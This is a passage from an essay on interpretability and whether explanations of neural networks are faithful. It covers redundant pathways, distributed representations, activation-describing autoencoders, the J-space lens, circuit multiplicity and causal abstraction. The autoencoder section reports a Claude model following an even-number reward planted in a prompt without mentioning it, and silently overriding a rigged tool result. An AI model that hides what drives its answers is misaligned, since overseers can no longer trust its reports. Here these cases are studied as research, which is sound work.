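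No single head is enough on its own either, so this case is closer to an election won by a wide margin than to two rocks hitting a bottle, where either rock would break it. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, calls the status of factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient one of the main difficulties in finding the causes of complex events. The difficulty arises less often in PaliGemma 3B, a smaller model, where only 35.3% of the changes were beyond the reach of any single head and one head accounted for about 60% of the group's effect.

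One way to repair the test is to hold part of the situation fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) illustrates this method, which comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A lender refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked, found her credit was bad, and refused her anyway. But if we change only her gender and hold fixed the fact that she failed no credit check, she gets the loan, so her gender counts as a cause of the refusal.

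The same method works for the network with a backup. If we hold B at the 0 it contributed in the original run and remove A, the score drops from 4 to 0, so A was a cause. If we instead hold A at 4 and remove B, the score stays at 4, so B was not a cause. Researchers already do something very similar when they measure direct effects, which is why these measurements picked out the name movers even though removing them did little.

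If both routes run, holding B at its original value of 4 doesn't reveal A's contribution, because the answer stays the same when A is removed, whether or not B is held fixed. One has to remove A and B together, and then it makes sense to say that each was part of what caused the answer.

### Which explanation would be true?

The table compares three explanations that a person or a model might give for the answer. It covers these two networks and a third in which A and B add 2 each, so the network needs both to reach 3. Claude's sum resembles the third network because the model needs both the rough size and the last digit to get 95.

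| | Both needed | Both run, either is enough | B is a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from A and B | 2 and 2 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 0 |
| Does the answer change without A? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the answer change without B? | Yes | No | No |
| "It used A" | True but incomplete | True but incomplete | True |
| "It used A and B" | True | True | False |
| "Either would have sufficed" | False | True | True |

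"Either would have sufficed" is true of both networks that survive the loss of a route, but it leaves open which routes ran. If B is a backup, "it used A" correctly identifies the route that ran, but someone who relied on it to prevent the answer by removing A would fail, because B would take over. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the one that has the effect in the intact network or the circuit that compensates after an ablation. In this example, A produced the answer, and B explains why the answer would have survived without A. We need to choose between them only if we insist on a single responsible part.

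In their requirements for a faithful explanation, Barez and colleagues treat a reasoning step as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. Applied to parts of a network, that rule would make A irrelevant in both of the networks where either route is enough, including the one where A alone produced the answer. Tests that delete steps from a model's written reasoning can go wrong in the same way. Barez and colleagues also require an explanation to include every critical cause, which is easier to satisfy, provided that "critical" covers causes that matter only together.

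Real networks are less tidy than the table. If a backup compensates linearly, it rarely contributes exactly nothing. For example, B might add 4 points minus what A adds, which is 0 on a prompt where A adds 4 and 3 on a prompt where A adds 1. "It used A" would then fully explain the network's answer to the first prompt but poorly explain its answer to the second, although the network is the same.

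For each prompt, there is still a fact about which routes ran, how much each contributed, and what would have happened without them, even if it takes several experiments to find out. If two routes ran, there are two definite processes for an explanation to match instead of a single one.

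## Can a distributed network contain separate reasoning steps?

The networks with routes A and B had parts that a researcher could remove one at a time. In 1990, three philosophers argued that some networks have no such parts. They reasoned that if every connection helps to store everything a network has learned, it makes no sense to ask which piece of knowledge produced a particular answer. This goes further than parallel pathways or backups, because it would mean that an explanation has no fact to match.

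### How two numbers can represent three animals

A unit is a single number that the network computes, such as the output of a neuron. In a distributed representation, a pattern of values across many units represents a concept, and each unit is part of the patterns for many concepts. The alternative is a local representation, in which each concept has its own unit.

Distributed representations save space by letting a network represent more things than it has units. Suppose a network has two units and must represent cats, dogs and fish. The units' two values can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and each animal can be given an arrow from the centre, with the three arrows 120° apart. To check for a dog, the network measures how far the point lies along the dog arrow. A point one step along the dog arrow lies half a step backwards along the other two, so if the network ignores negative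 readings, only "dog" registers. If a cat and a dog appear together, each reads as half a step and the fish reads as negative.

In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units, and the concepts interfere slightly with one another. Thousands of units allow a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the interference stays small as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore look for features along directions that cut across many units. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" sometimes means the internal pattern (which philosophers call the vehicle) and sometimes the thing it represents (the content).

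### The argument from 1990

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon made their argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks, and folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" begins with the claim that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items that have a meaning and cause behaviour. For example, Alice wants to read her e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do each at the office. Either belief would have been enough to send her there, but common sense still allows that only the one about e-mail did so on that occasion.

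Ramsey, Stich and Garon then consider a network that stores what it knows in its connection weights, spreads each item over many weights, and has individual units with no obvious meaning. They argue that the weights that store one belief also store the others, and that all of these weights help produce every output. They infer that there is no fact about which stored belief produced a given output. If human memory is a network of this kind, they conclude, people have no beliefs in the everyday sense. That conclusion depends on how the brain works, but the step about networks applies directly to language models.

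Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, 4 units in the middle and 1 output unit to judge whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" were true. It learned 16 sentences, coded as strings of zeros and ones, and stored them all in the same 68 connections. They then trained another network on those sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights were different throughout, although both networks gave the same verdicts on the original 16. They concluded that networks that store "Dogs have fur" need not share any feature that can be identified in terms of units and weights.

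The argument's comparison of two networks is weaker than its claim that every part of a network contributes to every output. The Clock and Pizza networks also differ internally while giving the same answers, and researchers could still tell them apart.

### Does every stored belief take part?

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel rejected this step in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994). In their counterexample, the same units and connections encode several beliefs, but one belief can be causally active while the others are not.

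A much smaller case shows how this is possible. Take a unit that multiplies its two inputs by the weights 3 and 1 and adds the results. Dogs arrive as the inputs (1, 1) and fish as (1, −1). The output is 3 + 1 = 4 for dogs and 3 − 1 = 2 for fish, so both weights do some work each time. But one can also write the weights as a sum of two stored items:

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1).

The dog item contributes 4 to the output for dogs and 0 for fish, while the fish item contributes 2 for fish and 0 for dogs. Both outputs depend on every weight, but each comes from only one stored item. For an input between the two, such as (1, 0.5), the dog item contributes 3 and the fish item 0.5, so the output comes mostly from the dog item.

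Something similar works in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed single facts by adding one such item to the weights of one feed-forward block. After one edit, the model completed text as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. In later tests, such edits often failed to carry over to other facts that follow from the changed one, so stored facts are only partly separate.

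But (3, 1) also equals 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and nothing in the weights favours either way of splitting it. The split into dogs and fish is better only because the inputs arrive in those patterns. So the reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon works only if there is a fact about which directions a network uses.

Another reply identifies beliefs with patterns of activation instead of weights. Ramsey, Stich and Garon objected that a person keeps a belief while thinking of something else, whereas a pattern of activation lasts only a moment. This is a fair objection to an account of where a network stores its beliefs, but it matters much less for faithfulness. A step in reasoning is an event, and an explanation of an answer has to match what was active while the network produced it.

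Paul Smolensky had already proposed a milder view in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He held that symbolic descriptions are approximately true of networks, much as Newton's mechanics is approximately true of a world that obeys quantum mechanics. In his example, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it appears in a cup. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a different pattern. These patterns resemble one another, but no single symbol for coffee recurs in all of them. On this view, "the model worked out that the animal was a spider" could be approximately true, as "planets move in ellipses" is.

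### Concepts and propositions

Separate reasoning steps could share units in a distributed network if they correspond to different directions in its activations, and features provide such directions, at least in part. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed Claude's features for a number ending in 6, they removed that information but left the rough size of the sum mostly intact, although neither had its own dedicated units.

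A belief is more than a concept, though. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that Dallas is in Texas, and attitudes to it include believing it, wanting it to be true and assigning it a probability. His goal is "thought logging", or recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time, and he finds that current methods achieve this only partly.

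An active feature for Texas shows that Texas is involved somehow, but not whether the model believes that Dallas is in Texas, doubts it or is only reading about it. This matters because an explanation such as "because Dallas is in Texas" attributes a belief to the model.

### Translating activations into sentences

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for describing a model's activations in whole sentences, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy receives an activation from the model under study and writes a short description of it. The other tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reproduction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

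This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the passages that the activations came from. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reproduction, accuracy was around 0.3 to 0.4 after this step and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with further training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code.

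Researchers can also edit the descriptions to change what the model does. In one test, the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the activation at one token, changed the reward to a penalty, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. The edit didn't specify a number to output, so it seems to have changed something like the belief that even numbers earn a reward. Editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

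The main weakness is that the descriptions often contain false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several positions were right more often than those that did not. The researchers could check only claims about the text. There is usually nothing to check claims about the model's beliefs against, and since training began with summaries, a description might partly reflect what any reader would guess from the passage.

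For this reason, the researchers use the method to form hypotheses, which they test in other ways. In one case, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and had relied on that. A graph of features, like the one for 36 + 59, supported this by showing that the final answer drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the model's own earlier result. The researchers could therefore tell which of two possible sources in the same distributed network had more influence.

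### The part a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, use a method that produces single words instead of sentences but comes with stronger causal evidence. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activation would change the network's final vectors, at the same position and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a grid of numbers, *J*. For an activation *h*, the lens then gives

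word probabilities = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the grid that normally produces the scores for the next token and norm is the usual rescaling. Averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular text.

Each vocabulary token gets its own direction in this way. J-space is the researchers' name for the part of an activation that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually at most 25. J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations.

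The J-space nevertheless carries many intermediate steps. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, it answered 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such replacements produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

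To see whether the J-space was special, the researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when they kept the remainder from affecting the J-space.

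Steps can also appear in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens's strongest reading was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Interventions confirmed that these layers mattered for the corresponding steps. The steps all occurred in one forward pass, before the model wrote anything.

Not all processing goes through the J-space. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, swapping the numbers for the length of a line of text changed the length the model reported but not where it started a new line.

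Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, part of a theory of human consciousness. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace, a shared space that they can all read. They claim that the J-space and the global workspace have similar functions, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

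They note that the lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, that some of its readings make no sense, and that nobody knows how information gets into the J-space. The lens also shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs or to a question about whether they do. So neither method produces the log that Chalmers wants, because the natural language method gives propositions that are often unreliable and the lens gives more reliable concepts but no propositions.

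Gurnee and colleagues also invited outside commentary. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long accept that some representations are specially accessible but doubt that these form a single stream. The lens selects directions that affect what the model later says, so it could group representations that work through unrelated mechanisms. This is a good reason not to treat the J-space as the model's single line of thought. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings in a model with public weights.

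### How much of the argument survives?

Dehaene and colleagues describe the J-space as a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else. Exchanging only the "spider" direction changes the answer in the way one would expect if "spider" had helped produce it. By the reasoning of 1990, it should make no sense to ask whether it did, because the units are shared. That reasoning is therefore wrong to infer that shared units rule out separate causes, at least for what is active during a forward pass.

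The Spanish passage offers a parallel to Alice's case. "Spanish" was present in the J-space while the model continued the passage, as it was when the model had to name the language. But changing it did not affect the continuation, so something else kept the text in Spanish. Alice likewise has a belief that would explain her trip even if it played no part in causing it. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought that a distributed network leaves no room for this distinction between a state that is present and one that causes the behavior, but this experiment draws it.

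Separate causes also aren't limited to what a model can put into words. Claude 3.5 Haiku has separable features for last digits, although it did not mention them when it explained its sum. The J-space matters more for which steps a model could report accurately. Opus 4.5 might truthfully report that it reached 21 before 42, but if it adds 4 and 17 as Haiku does, it gets 21 through parallel pathways, and it isn't clear whether it could report those. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words in other prompts, the swaps often failed, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

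The argument is stronger for stored beliefs. An experiment can show that "spider" was active without showing where the weights store the fact that spiders have eight legs, or whether they store it separately from facts about ants.

There is also no agreed way to decide how finely to divide a network. When researchers train a tool to split activations into features, their settings affect how many features they get, so one broad feature can become several narrow ones. Williams and colleagues consider this a problem only if one expects a single correct division. They judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding, and they allow different divisions for different purposes. A division can still be wrong. For example, one that treated "spider" as irrelevant to the number of legs would predict the wrong result when someone replaced it with "ant".

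## Can experiments single out one algorithm inside a network?

An experiment such as swapping "spider" for "ant" can show that a description of a network is wrong. But many other descriptions may still fit the results, and nobody can be confident that an explanation is faithful while others are equally good.

### Two ways to look for an algorithm

Some researchers start with the network. They search for a circuit that reproduces a behaviour on its own, then work out what each part of the circuit does. Wang and colleagues found the GPT-2 circuit for Mary and John this way. Others start with an algorithm, such as carrying digits, and look for activations in the network that behave like the algorithm's intermediate results.

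A researcher who starts with an algorithm needs an alignment map, a rule that matches internal states of the network to states of the algorithm. For 36 + 59, the map might assign the carried digit to a certain group of neurons. An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test this. The researcher runs the network on 42 + 17, where there is nothing to carry, and records the values of those neurons. The researcher then runs it on 36 + 59 and, partway through, replaces the neurons' values with the recorded ones. If the neurons hold the carried digit, the network should now output 85, because the schoolbook method without the carry gives 5 in the last place and 3 + 5 = 8 in the tens.

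Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and count how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts:

interchange intervention accuracy = pairs on which network and algorithm agree ÷ all pairs tested.

This is a harder test than matching outputs. A network that adds correctly by some other method gives 95 for 36 + 59 but would probably not give 85 after the swap. The test's strictness depends on the map, though, because a complicated enough map can give a high score to an algorithm that the network does not run.

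### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether these methods always lead to a single explanation. They wanted to try every candidate explanation, so they trained small networks on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation consisted of an algorithm built from logical operations such as "and" and "or", plus a statement of which neurons carry out each operation.

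They ran every possible circuit in the network by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with any logical operation that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

One experiment started with only two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that matched their intermediate results. It found 159 alignment maps with a perfect score, even after leaving out maps that a broader one already covered, and both algorithms had perfect maps.

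A network can have many compatible explanations, since people may want to explain different behaviours or describe the same one in more or less detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore kept the behaviour and the method of simplifying fixed. They called two explanations incompatible if the two still differed in the algorithm or in the neurons assigned to it.

This definition is broad. If two neurons both carry the information that at least one input is 1, an explanation that mentions one neuron and an explanation that mentions the other count as incompatible, but each may describe part of the network correctly, as with routes A and B. Some of the algorithms also differ only in wording. The appendix to the paper lists four algorithms with perfect maps for another XOR network. One computes "at least one" and "not both", and outputs 1 if the two statements are true. Another computes "both" and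 "neither", and outputs 1 if the two statements are false. These algorithms can use the same two neurons and differ only in whether a high activation means yes or no.

Other differences are more substantial. The appendix also lists 24 sets of labels for a single circuit in that network. One neuron in the circuit has a high activation if exactly one input is 1, a lower activation if neither is, and the lowest if both are. Two yes-or-no labels fit all these activations, depending on the cut-off. With a low cut-off the neuron detects "not both", and with a high one it detects "exactly one", which would mean that the network already has the answer at that point.

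Two more sets of labels disagree only about whether the output neuron depends on just one or both of the two neurons before it. They predict different outputs only when both of those neurons are low at once, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could create that state, so in this case one more experiment could decide between them.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers had two neurons each, the median was 38 explanations starting from circuits and 8 starting from algorithms. With five neurons each, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal map, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

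### How far do these results reach?

These networks are toys, and a language model may have less room for duplicate mechanisms because it has to do a huge number of things with its weights. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained one network on several logical functions at once. The number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, but adding a fifth and a sixth made no significant difference.

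They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. The early layers had up to 784 neurons, too many for an exhaustive search, but the last part had only three neurons per layer, and there they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any circuit that works in the early layers can continue into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. This shows that the problem can occur inside a larger network, but it is limited evidence about scale because the part they counted was as small as the XOR networks.

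They also argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. That is a reasonable request, but it doesn't establish that language models have the problem to the same degree.

Another objection is that researchers could choose the circuit with the fewest parts, since scientists usually prefer simpler theories. Méloux and colleagues reply that one extra neuron would be a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity also did not narrow the candidates to one circuit in their experiments.

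They are more sympathetic to stricter criteria. The accuracy score checks the neurons that the map mentions, but an explanation could also be required to account for the neurons it leaves out. An explanation that named only one of two duplicate neurons would then fail. They also recommend requiring several independent kinds of evidence. Both proposals seem right, but the paper does not show how many of its 45,702 explanations would meet them.

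### What a circuit's score measures

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check how much their results depend on how they test a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) does this for the circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John. When the researchers who discovered that circuit replaced everything outside it with average activations, the circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the two names' scores.

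Miller and colleagues varied this test slightly by cutting individual connections instead of whole components, using activations from a different sentence instead of averages, or applying the change at every position in the text instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. The version that cuts connections at particular positions best matches the original claim about the circuit, and its median score was well above 100%. The circuit also fit individual sentences poorly, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

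Some of this disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that they understood completely, because its weights were translated from a written program rather than learned in training. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that information with its counterpart from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros breaks the program, which makes the connection appear essential.

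Earlier researchers had included this connection in the correct circuit, so the automatic search methods they tested with replacements from other inputs seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same type of replacement, all three methods found it perfectly. Similarly, in GPT-2, replacing activations with zeros identifies a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name, while replacing them with averages identifies the part that chooses between names. Both descriptions can be correct, as long as researchers state which question they answered.

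*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured what happens when many such choices vary at once. European law motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. If providers use circuits for this, two competent analysts ought to reach compatible conclusions.

Mahale tested GPT-2 small on the same kind of sentence and varied seven choices:

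- the objective that guides the search for a circuit
- the type of ablation
- the sentences that supply replacement activations
- the measure of success
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the version of the prompts
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of how many components it has and whether most are in early, middle or late layers.

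Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The measure of success mattered most, and holding it constant reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour involves many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) was that it involves few components, mainly in late layers.

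Mahale goes too far in calling these two statements contradictory, because a small circuit in the late layers could be part of a larger one with most of its components in earlier layers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and looked only at their layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches agree more often than chance, but not reliably enough for an audit.

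The circuits in the XOR study were all perfect, whereas the accuracy of Mahale's circuits ranged from 51% to 95% depending on their size. Some of the disagreement is therefore between explanations too inaccurate to accept. But even circuits of the most accurate size tended to fail on different sentences, so they weren't just the same mechanism described differently. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

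### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers who start with an algorithm often search for an alignment map automatically. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, starts with a direction in the activations and adjusts it until swapping values along that direction changes the network's output as it would change the algorithm's. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a search can succeed by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

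They illustrate this with a network that outputs whatever number it receives. It turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes

output = 2 × second number + third number.

The first number affects nothing. The second could affect the output, but it is dormant because it is always 0. The third number alone determines the output.

Suppose the input is 3, so the hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3), and someone swaps in values from a run on 7, where they are (7, 0, 7). Swapping the third number gives (3, 0, 7) and an output of 7, as it should. But one can also swap along the diagonal between the first two numbers, which means changing both by the same amount until their total matches the total in the other run. The total has to rise from 3 to 7, so each number rises by 2. The result is (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. This swap also gives the correct output, even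 though it doesn't change the third number, which normally determines the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In one feed-forward block, the search found a direction that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Swapping values along it removed 46.7% of the gap between the names' scores. But swapping the block's entire activation widened the gap by 8%, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that block. Part of the direction can't influence the output by itself, like the first number in the toy network. Without that part, the swap removed only 13.5% of the gap.

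The search also found a direction that the network does use, in the running total after the same layer. Further experiments on the heads that read this information confirmed the direction's role.

The illusion also affects conclusions drawn from editing facts in a model. Makelov and colleagues show that adding an item to a block's weights can work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the block stored the fact. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome therefore doesn't show where the model had stored the tower's location.

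Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They also blamed the illusions in the experiments on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out a result that gives them some support. The direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than swapping the entire activation at the same place, 140.7% against 123.6%, so a direction that outperforms the whole activation is not necessarily an illusion.

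The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that their method still gives explanations that let people predict and manipulate the model, while Makelov and colleagues wanted to know what the model does when nobody intervenes on it. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state their goals.

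That seems right about the goals, but they are not equally relevant to faithfulness. Someone who wants to change a model's answer can use a dormant pathway as well as any other, but an explanation of how the model reached its answer should leave that pathway out, because it was inactive at the time. The experiments on GPT-2 could distinguish dormant pathways from active ones by comparing the direction with the whole activation and by removing the part that has no effect of its own.

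### Would more experiments leave one explanation?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had made thousands of statistical comparisons without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases in which researchers obtained convincing explanations of networks with random weights. In one of its own tests, simple classifiers used the activations of BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. They beat guessing at every layer but did not do significantly better than classifiers that used copies of BERT with random weights.

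A comparison with random networks can expose explanations of this sort, but it can't choose between several explanations that fit a trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* approaches that problem by defining the task. Researchers have to specify which questions an explanation must answer correctly, which explanations they allow, and how they measure errors. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only allowed candidate with the smallest error.

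The paper's example is another network that runs two routes, either of which is enough to produce the output. It copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to A and to B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If an explanation only has to reproduce the output on ordinary inputs, "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" are all perfect. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B play identical roles.

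Now suppose a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes "A alone" in the same way, leaving only "A and B". Adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. In a large network the right questions are hard to find, because a duplicate route may be active only in some contexts and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

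Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. People who can only look at them, weigh them or pick them up will find no difference. The filings were different all along, but people need the right test, in this case a magnet, to detect it.

Further experiments could distinguish most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for the XOR networks. The researchers counted circuits that gave correct outputs, labels that fitted the activations, and maps that passed interchange interventions. These criteria use only some of the available evidence, because researchers can set any activation in a network to any value and record everything that follows. The results therefore show underdetermination relative to those criteria. Showing indeterminacy would require conflicting explanations that all agree with the result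 of every possible experiment.

The neuron's three levels of activation are a fact about the network, even though no fact determines which cut-off is correct for a yes-or-no label. The two possible labels simplify the three levels in different ways, so someone who reports all three levels doesn't have to choose between them.

The toy network in the dispute over dormant pathways is harder to dismiss. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the axes used to measure its three hidden numbers can be rotated without changing anything the network computes. After a suitable rotation, the diagonal direction carries the input to the output, and two other directions become the disconnected and the dormant one. In that network, then, which direction "really" carries the input is a matter of convention. They argue that real transformers don't allow this, because the rotation would have to mix the activations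 of separate components. If they are right, a transformer's structure rules out some descriptions that its behaviour alone would permit.

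## Could a network count as running every algorithm?

Which algorithms a network can count as running depends on how freely we may match its states to an algorithm's steps. Long before anyone traced a language model's computations, some philosophers argued that any object runs any program if the matching is loose enough.

### Objects that run any program

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a limited number of states and has a fixed rule for moving to the next one. For example, the schoolbook method might add 36 + 59 in four states: the start, a 5 in the units place with a carried 1, a 9 in the tens place, and the answer 95. Suppose a cup of tea cools from 80°C to 77°C. If 80°C stands for the start, 79°C for the 5 with the carried 1, 78°C for the 9 and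 77°C for the answer, the cup goes through the steps of the sum in the right order. Such a mapping exists for any object and any sequence of steps, because an object never returns to exactly the same overall state and so always has a new state to pair with the next step.

In a well-known 1992 argument, John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall matched the program's structure. He concluded that computation is something an observer assigns to an object, not a physical property of it. This is a strong form of indeterminacy. If Searle was right, there is no fact about whether a network adds numbers by carrying digits.

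David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's map covers only what the object happened to do. If the sum had been 42 + 17, the tea would have cooled in the same way, although the schoolbook method would have had nothing to carry. An object implements a method only if it would also have gone through the right steps in other cases. Chalmers found that even this was too weak for automata whose states have no internal parts. He required the states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object, and the object's parts to affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. A cup of tea does not meet this requirement, because no part of it holds a carried digit.

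### Causal abstraction, step by step

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to turn Chalmers's idea into a precise definition.

The definition starts with a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each that sets its value from the values of others. Both a network and an algorithm can take this form. In a network, the variables are activations, and the rules come from the weights and the non-linear functions. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value.

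The alignment map assigns a group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm, and translates the group's values into a value for that variable. It also translates interventions. Setting a group of activations to certain values in the network corresponds to setting the algorithm's variable to whatever those values stand for. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the map covers,

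translate(run the network with *i*) = run the algorithm with translate(*i*).

For a network to count as running an algorithm, two procedures have to give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, let it finish, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the intervention and make it in the algorithm. Interchange accuracy measures how often the final answers agree.

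Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thinking in children and animals. There are two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the objects in one pair are related (same or different) in the same way as the objects in the other. If each object is a 0 or a 1, a simple algorithm is:

- *B*₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
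- *B*₂ is 1 if the last two inputs are equal, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, and 0 otherwise.

Engineers call a component that outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal an XNOR gate, so the algorithm consists of three XNOR gates.

The network has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. It uses the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone. The units in the first hidden layer are

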